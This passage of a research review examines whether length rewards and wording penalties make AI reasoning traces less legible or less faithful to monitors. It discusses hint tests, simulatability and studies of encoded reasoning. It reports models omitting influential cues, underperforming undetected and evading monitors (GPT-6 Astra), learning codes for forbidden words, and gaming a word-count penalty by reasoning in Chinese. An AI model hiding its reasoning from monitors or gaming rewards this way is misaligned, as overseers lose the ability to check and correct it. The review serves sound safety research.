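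The token count covers one passage from one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't rule out savings elsewhere. Dropping a verb, unlike dropping a letter, usually does save a token, and the length penalty may well have encouraged that. But a penalty that is the same for every token gives a model no reason to be wordy at the start and clipped at the end. People's notes often follow that pattern once they have settled on their abbreviations. Either way, the shorthand was legible, since a reader who had the start of the trace could work out that "Dg" meant "Dog".

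### Unreadable text in released models

Studies of released models make stronger claims of unreadable reasoning. The best known, Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined traces from 14 models. Jose found that three open models, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. Claude models produced more legible reasoning. Larger models tended to produce less legible traces than smaller ones with the same kind of training, and traces were less legible on harder questions.

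Jose also tested whether the models needed the unreadable text. He cut each trace off where it fell below a legibility threshold and had the models continue from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. If that result holds, the models were using the unreadable text to reach their answers, as they would if it encoded reasoning.

The finding for R1 has largely failed to replicate. Jose had accessed R1 through Targon, one of several companies that host open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 hard science questions using another host, Novita. A grading model scored each trace for illegibility, with higher scores meaning less legible text. The average fell from 4.3 to about 2.3. No trace scored above 5 in the rerun, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. A commenter on the post had also struggled to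 reproduce the R1 result.

The rerun also gave more accurate answers. Novita's copy of R1 was wrong on 28.8% of its attempts and Targon's on 40.3%. The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces had been least legible, with Novita's copy wrong 48% of the time and Targon's 78%. Nostalgebraist concluded that Targon had probably set the model up badly and that this caused the gibberish. Jose found the argument convincing and accepted that faulty setups had contaminated his results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence.

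Jose and nostalgebraist still disagreed about whether the unreadable text was useful. Jose pointed out that it could help a model more than writing nothing, even if readable reasoning would help more. Nostalgebraist agreed that the rerun had tested only the comparison with readable reasoning, but suspected that the gibberish was no better than writing nothing either. Jose had also drawn 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall link between legibility and correctness, although accuracy rose or fell with legibility on some individual questions.

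The 53% drop doesn't settle this either. The SPAR researchers note that a trace with a part missing is unlike anything in the model's training data, so accuracy might fall whatever the missing part contained. They suggest a fairer test, which they credit to Fabien Roger. Researchers would train one copy of a base model on complete traces and another on the same traces with the gibberish deleted, then compare the two models' performance.

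OpenAI's o3 is a more persistent case, since an outside company's servers can't explain its odd vocabulary. Its traces include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on hard science questions than in tests of whether the model would scheme against its developers.

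In a March 2026 OpenAI post, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common over that period, and more often referred to whoever might be overseeing or grading the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to identify these terms. The words are ordinary English and the sentences are still readable, so a monitor could take them at face value and miss the references to oversight or grading.

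The repeated nonsense seems to have a different cause. Another commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, who had worked on the 2025 study, attributed it almost entirely to the later safety training, in which OpenAI trained directly on the text of traces. The commenter said o3's vocabulary had already drifted before that stage, but the repetition was largely absent. Nostalgebraist agreed that the repetition probably wasn't helping o3 reason. Neither reported testing o3 with the odd words removed or replaced, so it is still unknown whether o3 needed them.

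Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, according to OpenAI's 2026 system card for the model. The figure for GPT-5 was 0.016%. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The system card doesn't attribute them to a length reward or any other cause, or say whether they helped the model. OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra concerned omission rather than unreadable wording.

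### Rival explanations for the odd text

Outcome-only training can make traces less readable without any reward for brevity. According to commenters on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* and *The unintelligibility is ours*, R1 had no length penalty, and DeepSeek added supervised training on readable traces because R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, had written traces that were hard to follow. Wording can drift in any direction under outcome-only training, including towards longer text. Jose's truncation test is the main evidence that models need such text, but it includes results from the faulty setup.

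High sampling temperature is the cause of unreadable reasoning with the clearest experimental support. Temperature controls how closely sampling follows the model's own probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 it follows them exactly. At 1.5, a token a million times less likely than the most likely one becomes only ten thousand times less likely. With 100,000 or more tokens in a vocabulary, strange ones then appear often.

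The SPAR researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on school maths problems, with a small bonus for unpredictable text. Its accuracy rose or held steady while its traces filled with odd words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". The researchers saw little or none of this at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus. In a longer run on about 64,000 Big-Math problems, the high temperature had the same effect even without the bonus. The resulting model wrote some nonsense even at a sampling temperature of 1.

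The coherent reasoning between the nonsense words contained everything needed for the answer, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense. The researchers judged this by reading the traces, which is weaker evidence than deleting the odd words and checking whether the answers change. The same words recurred in independent runs, so chance alone can't explain them, and the starting model may already have favoured them. The researchers thought a model might eventually learn to use such words in its reasoning with longer training.

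They also reversed the usual KL term, rewarding the model for moving away from its reference model. At ordinary temperatures, the model solved the problem in plain language and then added a long tail of junk, in one case hundreds of repeated punctuation marks. Text that comes after a finished solution can't have helped produce it. At a temperature of 0.3, the model stayed fully legible. Rewarding strange text was therefore not enough to make the model's reasoning strange, because it could earn the reward much more easily by adding junk after the solution.

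A target length can also produce gibberish by requiring more text than is useful. One developer was training Qwen3-4B to forecast events in prediction markets and found that its traces kept getting shorter, apparently because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. The developer then penalised traces that strayed more than 200 tokens from a length of 1,000, and the model produced sentences that sounded like analysis but meant very little. A looser target of 600 tokens, give or take 400, gave normal traces, while a target near the original length of 1,600 gave complete gibberish. The strange text in this case was padding, so strange text is not necessarily a sign of compression. However, the report is informal, and the developer had deleted the logs.

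Some of the text in a trace may be left over from earlier in training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes this argument by analogy with organs that have lost their function. A phrase that appeared alongside right answers early on can become a habit, even if it never helped produce them, and can persist after the model no longer needs it.

Andy Arditi tested a model that had been rewarded for deciding loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. It followed the rule 99.5% of the time when it wrote a trace first. When he made it decide immediately, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. The post attributes the gap to the unfamiliar format. That is plausible, but a drop of 18 to 26 points on a yes-or-no decision is large enough that the trace may have helped the model decide.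 The traces were also perfectly readable, so the experiment shows that a model can keep writing text it mostly doesn't need, but not that such text becomes strange.

A length reward should remove leftover text, which uses tokens without earning any reward. The post's author accepts that a penalty would probably do this, but warns that it would also encourage the model to fit more hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. In the loan task, the author expects that a length reward would eventually leave no reasoning trace at all. So o3's repeated words are poor evidence for compression, because a model under pressure to save tokens gains nothing by writing "disclaim" twice.

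Training can favor short traces even when nobody has added a length reward. Another OpenAI model discussed in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* had learned to leave out words such as "the" and "is". The post suggests that its longest traces sometimes ran out of space or time before the answer and so received no reward, which would have the same effect as a hard budget. The commenter who had worked on the o3 study believes that every developer now uses some form of length penalty. If so, length penalties may explain why traces have become clipped, but they can't by themselves explain why o3's traces are so much odder than those of its rivals. Nostalgebraist, who has read traces from many developers' models, has seen nothing as hard to understand from the others.

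One small experiment looked for compression directly. If length pressure packs more information into each token, a model's token choices should become more varied, raising the entropy of its token frequencies. *Some evidence against the idea strange CoT stems from incentives to compress language* compared traces from versions of Qwen3-4B trained with and without reinforcement learning, and found that entropy was about 0.7 bits lower with it. The author calls this weak evidence. Token frequencies ignore context, and a model might first drop decorative words, which lowers entropy, and only later begin to compress, which would raise it again. Testing for that pattern would take many checkpoints from a single training run, and the author found no public model that offered them.

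## Do shortened traces that stay readable tell a monitor less?

Leaving out a step saves more tokens than abbreviating it, and the model doesn't have to learn a notation. In the spelling test, Qwen3-4B's shortened trace clearly showed that the model had skipped the word-by-word check. Omission is a bigger problem for a monitor when the trace doesn't show that a step is missing.

The two researchers who ran the spelling test also found a case like that. They gave the model the code for a class (a bundle of related functions) and asked it to turn one of them into a standalone function and return the full code. After training with a length penalty, the model wrote the standalone function correctly but often stopped copying out the class partway through, leaving out code that needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later function did need an edit, performance recovered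 fully. Another language model read the traces and couldn't detect the omissions, because the decision to stop early never appeared in the traces. The problem showed up on only two coding tasks, and the missing code was easy to restore, but it shows that a length penalty can change what a model does without leaving a sign in its trace.

Grading the text is the most direct way to look for omissions. The coverage score in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* measures whether a trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer. Its developers at Google DeepMind use a language model as the grader and tested it on traces they had deliberately damaged. But a trace can score high on coverage by giving a complete argument for an answer, even if it leaves out the real reason the model chose that answer. Studies of length rewards therefore tend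 to change the model's input and check whether the trace accounts for the change in its answers.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its trace shows that the cue influenced it. Anthropic's experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a hint test.

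Models don't give the same answer every time, so some switches to C would have happened without the cue. Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI accounted for this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) by comparing how often the model picks the cued option with and without the cue. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use the resulting score, *g*-mean², in their study of length rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times without a cue and picks C 15 times. With the cue, it picks C 60 times out of 100. The cue accounts for at least 45 of those 60 answers, or 75%. Nobody can tell which 45, so a monitor needs to flag only 75% of the 60 for a detection rate of 1. If it flags 36 of them, or 60%, its detection rate is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8.

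False alarms lower the score. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 10 of the 100 traces written without the cue, and 4 of the 40 in which the model saw the cue but chose another option. It correctly leaves 90% of the traces alone in both groups, so the score is

*g*-mean² = 0.8 · √(0.9 · 0.9) = 0.72

The general formula is

*g*-mean² = min(1, *f* / *e*) · √(*q*₀ · *q*₁)

Here *f* is the share of cued answers that the monitor flags, and *e* is the smallest share of them that the cue can account for. The term *q*₀ is the share of traces without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and *q*₁ is the same share for traces where the cue was present but the model chose another option. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

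Because *e* is a minimum, a monitor can get a perfect score while missing some answers that the cue influenced. The score also depends on how easily the cue sways the model. If the cue becomes more effective but the model otherwise behaves the same, *e* rises, and the monitor has to flag a larger share of answers to keep the same score.

### Using a trace to predict other answers

A hint test only shows whether a trace discloses the hint that researchers planted. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also measured faithfulness by simulatability gain, which is how much a trace helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions. They took this measure from Mayne and colleagues.

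A second language model acts as the predictor. It sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts what the first model will answer to a similar question. It does this once without the trace and once with it. If *a* is the share of predictions that turn out right, then

simulatability gain = (*a* with the trace − *a* without it) / (1 − *a* without it)

Suppose the predictor is right on 60 of 100 questions without traces and on 76 with them. The traces reduce its wrong predictions from 40 to 24, so the gain is 16 / 40 = 40%.

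A model that answers inconsistently limits this gain, however good its traces are. If it gives its most common answer to a question on 90% of attempts, even the best possible predictor is right only 90% of the time. In the example above, the gain can then be at most (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 75%. If the model gives its most common answer on only 80% of attempts, the maximum falls to 50%. Traces that still deliver the same fraction of the possible gain would see their score drop from 40% to 27%, even if they had not been shortened.

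### What happened to simulatability

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, on about 2,200 competition maths problems. They trained one copy of each model with Hou and colleagues' hard budget, one with Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length target, and one with Kimi k1.5's group-relative reward. They tested the exact-length copies at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, so the nine trained copies gave 15 settings in total.

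Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the reward kept the wording close to ordinary language. The shortened traces they quote are still in plain English. The researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, which may have limited how far the wording could drift.

They measured simulatability on seven sets of decisions. Six asked the model to predict something about a person from a description, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would leave. The seventh asked which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Each related question was a similar real case from the same set, and three models served as predictors. The table gives the average simulatability gain, in percent.

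| Setting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Hard budget | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group-relative reward | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| Target of 3,000 tokens | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Eight of those 11 used a target, and each model's three target settings came from a single trained copy, so the count overstates how widespread the result is. The hard budget lowered the gain on only one of the three models.

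Missing text does not explain most of these losses well. The group-relative reward cut Qwen3-8B's traces to 35% of their original length, and the gain rose. On the same model, the 3,000-token target gave a lower gain than the 512-token target, but it should have given a higher one if short traces were causing the loss. Across all 15 settings, the change in gain correlated at 0.87 with the change in the model's consistency, and at only 0.46 with the change in trace length.

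Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated how much of each loss came from inconsistency by measuring the drop in the ceiling. With the group-relative reward, Qwen3-4B's ceiling dropped from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model had reached about half of its ceiling, so if the trained copy did the same, the lower ceiling would account for about 7.6 points of the 9.5-point loss. The remaining fifth would come from the traces themselves. By this method, inconsistency accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where the gain fell. The other three settings all used Qwen3-4B.

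On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. With a 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The simulatability gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

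Olmo3-7B's shortened traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues count most of this loss as inconsistency, because the answers varied too much from one attempt to the next for any trace to predict them. This explains the score correctly, but someone who reads only one trace would still be too confident that glucose decides the answer. Inconsistency makes a trace less useful for oversight even when training has removed nothing from it.

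Some of the inconsistency probably comes from a loss of ability, which a length reward can cause without making the model hide its reasoning. After training on length targets, Olmo3-7B's accuracy on a standard maths test fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%. It also barely learned to follow the targets, as its maths traces averaged 1,231 tokens when the target was 512 and 1,422 when it was 3,000. Lost ability can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the group-relative reward cut Qwen3-4B's simulatability gain by nearly a third while changing its maths accuracy by no more than a point.

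Length rewards made answers more consistent on some tasks. When Qwen3-4B predicted whether a bank's customer would sign up for a product, length targets raised its consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the simulatability gain rose by about 20 points.

The traces themselves did become less informative when the model answered the two related questions differently. These cases matter most for judging omission, because something in the input changed the model's answer and the trace should help a reader see what. Even the original models' traces were misleading here, lowering the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points when a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10. In one pair of diabetes cases, the patients differed only in genetic risk. The original Olmo3-7B gave different answers for the two patients, but in its trace for one, it had dismissed genetic risk and settled on glucose,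 which led all three predictors to the wrong answer. In 10 of the 15 settings, length rewards made the traces in such cases lower accuracy by another 3 to 8 points.

### Which influences stay visible

Shortening the traces hurt a monitor looking for a planted influence less than it hurt a predictor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to suit the user. The model had to help a user with a question that has no single right answer, such as whether a tax credit is good policy. The planted cue was either a summary of the user's views or raw material that hinted at them, such as emails or browsing history. Another language model then read the trace and judged whether the user's views had shaped the answer.

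No trained copy scored more than 0.08 below its original model, even with traces cut to about 30% of their original length. The shortest traces still began by summarizing the user's profile and connected it to the answer. Training also didn't make the models noticeably more sycophantic, so the monitor's task was much the same as before.

The medical test gave worse results for very short traces. It used 150 medical exam questions, with an added sentence that pointed to a wrong option. The sentence claimed either that most colleagues believed that option or that doctors most often made that diagnosis. Most trained copies lost 0.1 or less on *g*-mean², but at the 512-token target all three models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

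The monitor failed in two ways. With Qwen3-8B, the trained model's traces mentioned the cue less often. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor found no use of the cue in 40%, compared with 6% for the original model. In one question, a teenager developed muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery. The cue pointed to cyproheptadine, but the correct drug was dantrolene. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original named the cue as its reason, while the trained version gave only a short clinical argument for the drug.

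Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but changed its role in the argument. In 37% of responses with the cued answer, up from 11% before training, the trace presented the cue as agreeing with a conclusion the model had already reached on clinical grounds. In one trace, the model wrote that colleagues "correctly identify" the cued answer. A search for the word "colleagues" would find that trace, but a reader would have no reason to think the colleagues' opinion had changed the model's answer.

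Qwen3-4B's score may have fallen partly because the claim about colleagues influenced its answers more. At the 512-token target, the claim raised the probability of the cued answer by 31 points, compared with 21 points in the original model, so the monitor may have had to flag a larger share of answers to keep its old score. The changes in the traces are still evidence of a real loss, since they don't depend on how the score is calculated.

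Sycophancy may have stayed visible because the user's views were relevant to the task. A model that is advising someone has a reason to describe that person, even in a short trace. On a medical question, the model can fill the whole trace with clinical argument, and mentioning a colleague's opinion can seem unnecessary. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The monitor also had different instructions in the two tests.

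### Why the original length matters

Admitting that a colleague's opinion mattered takes about one sentence, so even a trace of a few hundred tokens has room for it. The medical results fit this. At the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a hard budget, but it scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss in monitorability depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces, with a correlation of 0.68 across all settings.

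One plausible reason is that models explain their answers differently. A model that was always brief may mention the main influence on its answer early and skip the rest, while one that used to write at length may mention it somewhere in the middle, among several passes over the evidence. If training removes 80% of that longer trace, the model has to change what it includes, and the reward does not favor keeping the part a monitor needs.

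The evidence for relative length is fairly weak. The 512-token target, the tightest setting, also lowered accuracy, with Qwen3-4B falling from 89% to 69% on the maths test. A monitor might therefore have more trouble with such a model for reasons other than compression. The comparison between Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B doesn't isolate the effect of trace length, because the models and their rewards also differ.

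Earlier OpenAI research has the same problem. It found that a small model with a long trace was easier to monitor than a stronger model with a short one. The two models differ in more than trace length, so we can't use the comparison to predict what would happen if a developer trained either one to write shorter traces.

Two earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise also reached different results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks with a penalty that began above a fixed length. Each study tried only one kind of penalty. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment, models also learned to game the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a penalty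 that counts words by looking for spaces would miss most of them. If that is why the trick worked, the models were exploiting a flaw in the penalty rather than encoding their reasoning, since anyone who reads Chinese could follow the trace.

None of these experiments covers a long task in which a model has to hide a plan from a monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a test that adds a hidden harmful task to a complex ordinary one, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough for an evaluation.

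### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made traces less faithful. The two researchers who ran the spelling test later evaluated some of the same trained models and found that faithfulness instead rose as the penalty got stronger.

The difference comes mainly from what each group counted as faithful. Arora and Zanette took cases where the model had switched its answer to match a hint from a Stanford professor, and searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The other two researchers had a language model judge whether the trace used the hint as a reason for the answer. If a trace mentioned the professor's view, said the model would reason independently and then reached the professor's answer, it counted as faithful under the first measure but unfaithful under the second.

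The two measures can move in opposite directions, as this table of invented numbers shows. Each column describes 100 answers that switched to the hinted option.

| What the trace does with the hint | Original model | After a length reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions it but claims not to rely on it | 40 | 15 |
| Doesn't mention it | 40 | 55 |

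Traces that mention the hint fall from 60% to 45%, while traces that openly rely on it rise from 20% to 30%. Two people could therefore describe the same 200 traces correctly and disagree about whether the length reward had made them more faithful, if one used a keyword search, which would suggest less faithfulness, and the other looked for stated reasons, which would suggest more.

The better measure depends on what the monitor does next. A mention of the hint can be enough for an investigator who has time to rerun the question without it, but an automated monitor that has to decide from one trace needs the model to state how the hint affected its answer. The medical traces that presented colleagues as agreeing with the model mentioned the hint but revealed little about its effect.

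The two researchers also found that the same models mentioned the hint at quite different rates depending on whether it came at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They had to experiment with its position before they could reproduce Arora and Zanette's figures. They matched the figures for all but one of the trained models to within a 95% confidence interval, so the original measurements seem sound. For their own tests they put the hint in the middle, where it changed the most answers.

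They also tested their own length-penalised versions of Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 5,000 general-knowledge questions. By their measure, faithfulness rose roughly in line with compression on both models. This might be because shorter traces are more faithful anyway, and training made the model write more of them. To check, they calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its traces had the same lengths as the trained model's. Under the strongest penalty, length left about 59% of the improvement unexplained, and the researchers found no convincing explanation for that part.

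A follow-up question gave a similar result. The researchers showed each model its own trace and asked whether the hint had been a significant input into its decision. Because models tend to favour either yes or no, they also asked whether the model could confirm that it hadn't relied on the hint. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the model trained with a length penalty was more likely than the original model to admit using it. This held even when both models read traces written by the original model.

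These results seem to conflict with Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical test, whose monitor also looked for a stated influence. The amount of compression may explain some of the conflict. The two researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length and struggled to shorten it further without damaging the model's abilities. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment, the group-relative reward cut the output of a version of Qwen3-4B to about 16% of its original length on maths problems, and the 512-token target cut it to about 8%. Monitorability dropped sharply only with the 512-token target. The two researchers had warned that faithfulness might start to fall if they shortened the output further.

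In another experiment, summarised by NeuronFeed, researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B to write traces of different target lengths. Faithfulness fell on the simpler measure, with the shorter traces mentioning misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, while the hints steered the models' answers at nearly the same rate. The larger model lost slightly more of its faithfulness, which is a reason not to assume that bigger models will lose less. The summary reports only how often hints were mentioned, so it agrees with Arora and Zanette's result but can't show whether the models had become more open about relying on the hint in the remaining traces.

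### Does shortening explain GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the drop to Astra being better at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. It doesn't attribute the drop to shorter traces or mention a length reward. The longer system card reports that Astra's traces are often shorter and omit or weaken evidence, but it doesn't establish that either change caused the other.

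Shorter traces don't seem to fully explain why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes Astra's monitorability as significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths". If Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, the gap should mostly disappear when both models write the same amount.

OpenAI's comparison doesn't rule out compression, though. A more capable model may need 1,000 tokens for a problem that would have taken its predecessor 3,000. Matching the two at 1,000 tokens would then compare Astra's work on a hard problem with Sol's work on an easier one, and Astra's trace could still leave out more of the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest comparing a model with an otherwise identical copy trained without a length reward, whereas OpenAI compared two different models.

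Astra's architecture is another possible cause. The model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once and so can do more computation before writing a token. Fortune (2026) reports that this choice alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer see any of a model's reasoning steps. The experts were not necessarily alarmed because the technique had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor, so their alarm is not evidence about what caused the drop in Astra.

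OpenAI tested Astra in two ways, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The adversarial tests try to give the model an incentive to evade the monitor, while the non-adversarial tests don't alter the signals that reach the monitor. In the non-adversarial tests, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This is the most relevant result for length rewards, which aren't meant to make a model hide anything.

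The adversarial tests measure what Astra can leave out of its trace when it tries. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, where a model can act on its intentions without writing them in the trace.

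## Do models learn to encode reasoning when its wording is penalised?

Developers might penalise a trace's wording as well as its length, perhaps because customers will read the trace or because it describes something the model shouldn't do. Penalties on wording have produced the clearest cases of models rewording their reasoning and still relying on it. These cases are weaker evidence about length rewards than they may seem, because the main experiments didn't reward short traces and some penalised very short ones.

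### Teaching a model a code

Roger and Greenblatt showed in 2023 that a model can use a code in its reasoning if someone teaches it the code first. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a short biography of a user and a political question, and trained it to give the answer the user would agree with. The biography indicated the user's politics only indirectly, by giving a birth year and saying whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. For example, a user born in 1950 who disliked the president elected when they were 22 disliked Richard Nixon, who won in 1972, and is probably liberal. The model had to work out the election year before the party, and it couldn't do this reliably when it had to answer immediately.

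The biographies referred to 18 elections, from 1952 to 2020, and Roger and Greenblatt assigned a stock opening sentence to each election. For example, a sentence about deliberating over the matter stood for 1972. They then trained the model on 2,000 examples that began with the matching sentence and gave the answer immediately afterwards. The resulting models matched the user's politics significantly more often than models trained to answer directly, although the opening sentence would have looked like a bland introduction to a reader.

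Roger and Greenblatt checked whether any opening sentence would have helped, since even meaningless text gives a model extra forward passes. As a control, they trained a model to open with one of the 18 sentences at random, and it did no better than a model that answered directly. The benefit therefore came from the choice of sentence. In two of the six training runs, however, the model failed to learn the code accurately.

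This experiment shows that a model can use a code it has been given, but not that training would lead it to invent one. The examples supplied the whole dictionary, and the training neither penalised any wording nor rewarded brevity. A length reward would have discouraged this code, because choosing among 18 sentences conveys log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, and takes a full sentence, while writing "1972" conveys the same information in a token or two.

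### Forbidden words

Skaf and colleagues rewarded a model for correct answers and penalised it for using certain strings in its trace. They didn't tell it to encode its reasoning or give it a code to use. The penalised strings would normally express the reasoning, so the model couldn't just drop them without losing information it needed.

| Task | Penalised text | What the model wrote instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
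| Multiply two numbers | The asterisk | "times" |
| Multiply two numbers | Seven strings, including "times" and "by" | A typesetting command for a multiplication dot |
| Multiply two numbers | About 70 symbols and synonyms | A different character that looks like an asterisk |
| Track a coin | "Heads", "Tails" and shorter forms, down to "H" and "T" | "R" and "L", or other pairs of letters in other runs |
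| Answer questions about a story | The names of characters | Nicknames, initials, invented syllables and other substitutes |

In the multiplication task, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, always switched to another symbol with the same meaning. Anyone could still read the resulting text, and the switch evaded only a program that looked for exact matches. The coin task is more interesting because "R" and "L" have no prior connection with heads and tails.

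A reward for short traces alone would favour "H" and "T", the obvious shorthand for the two sides of a coin. Here the wording penalty discouraged those letters, and the model ended up using an arbitrary pair that was no shorter.

Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model was using its new letters. They wrote the start of its trace, up to and including the letter for the first flip, and let the model continue. The table shows the model's accuracy on 320 problems.

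| Text supplied at the start of the trace | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 98% |
| A label for the first flip, without a letter | 98% |
| The label followed by "R" | 56% |
| The label followed by "L" | 55% |

A fixed letter should be right on about half the problems. If the model always carried that letter through the rest of its trace, a wrong letter would reverse every later state and make the final answer wrong, so accuracy would fall to about 50%. The observed 55% to 56% suggests that the model recovered on roughly one in eight of the problems where the supplied letter was wrong and followed it on the rest, so its answers depended on the letters.

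Schulz and colleagues, who planted errors in their own models' traces, caution that such an error puts the model in a situation it never met in training. The test therefore shows only whether the model follows the trace or its internal computation when the two disagree. The same caution applies here, since the coin model could perhaps have tracked the coin without its letters if it had learned to, but it evidently hadn't come to rely on doing so.

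Skaf and colleagues tested whether a model penalised for using certain words would also replace similar words that had never been penalised. In ten separate runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and penalised it for writing the characters' names. The model also avoided names in the test stories that had never appeared in training, and began using substitutes for them almost as soon as the penalty was introduced. It had learned something like "don't write names" rather than a fixed replacement for each name.

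The evidence that the model relied on these substitutes to reason is less direct. Task performance dropped when the model almost stopped using names, then recovered as the substitutes became common, but Skaf and colleagues ran the prefill test only on the coin task. They also identified the substitutes by reading the traces, and some of their examples look more like confusion than like a code. In one, the model treated a name in the question as a typo and replaced it with another character's name. In an early version of the experiment, the prompt included an instruction to answer in lower case, which led the model to write names in lower case and so avoid the penalty.

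### Why the researchers had to protect the trace

A model can also avoid forbidden words by writing nothing. In the coin task, the penalty for *n* forbidden strings was roughly

1 − e^(−0.075*n*)

A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer in the correct format earned 0.1, so a model that guessed without writing a trace would average 0.55. A model that always answered correctly but named the coin's state six times would lose 0.36 and earn 0.64, slightly more than by guessing. With eleven mentions it would earn 0.44, less than by guessing. To earn the full 1 every time, a model would have to use a substitute for the forbidden words.

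Skaf and colleagues prevented this by subtracting 2 from the reward of any response of 30 tokens or fewer. They also introduced the word penalties in stages, so that the model learned the task before it had to change its vocabulary. In the story task, traces often collapsed, so they added a small bonus for every token to counteract the KL term, which favoured shorter traces. When they simply added the task score to the penalty on names, the model wrote random words that weren't names instead of answering the questions.

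Even with the trace protected, the model learned the coin code in only one of the three runs in the final experiment, after extensive tuning. It learned faster and more reliably when the prompt suggested a pair of substitute words. It also learned faster the more ready-made coded solutions the researchers added to the training batches. Skaf and colleagues call these results weak evidence that current models struggle to discover such codes unprompted. The difficulty of learning even a two-symbol code fits the argument that reinforcement learning can't favour a notation the model hardly ever writes.

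### Was the reasoning hidden?

Schulz and colleagues object that the models learned to avoid flagged words but kept their reasoning legible and hid none of it in innocent-looking text. They are right about what the experiment showed, since a reader can still tell that a trace full of "R" and "L" is tracking a coin.

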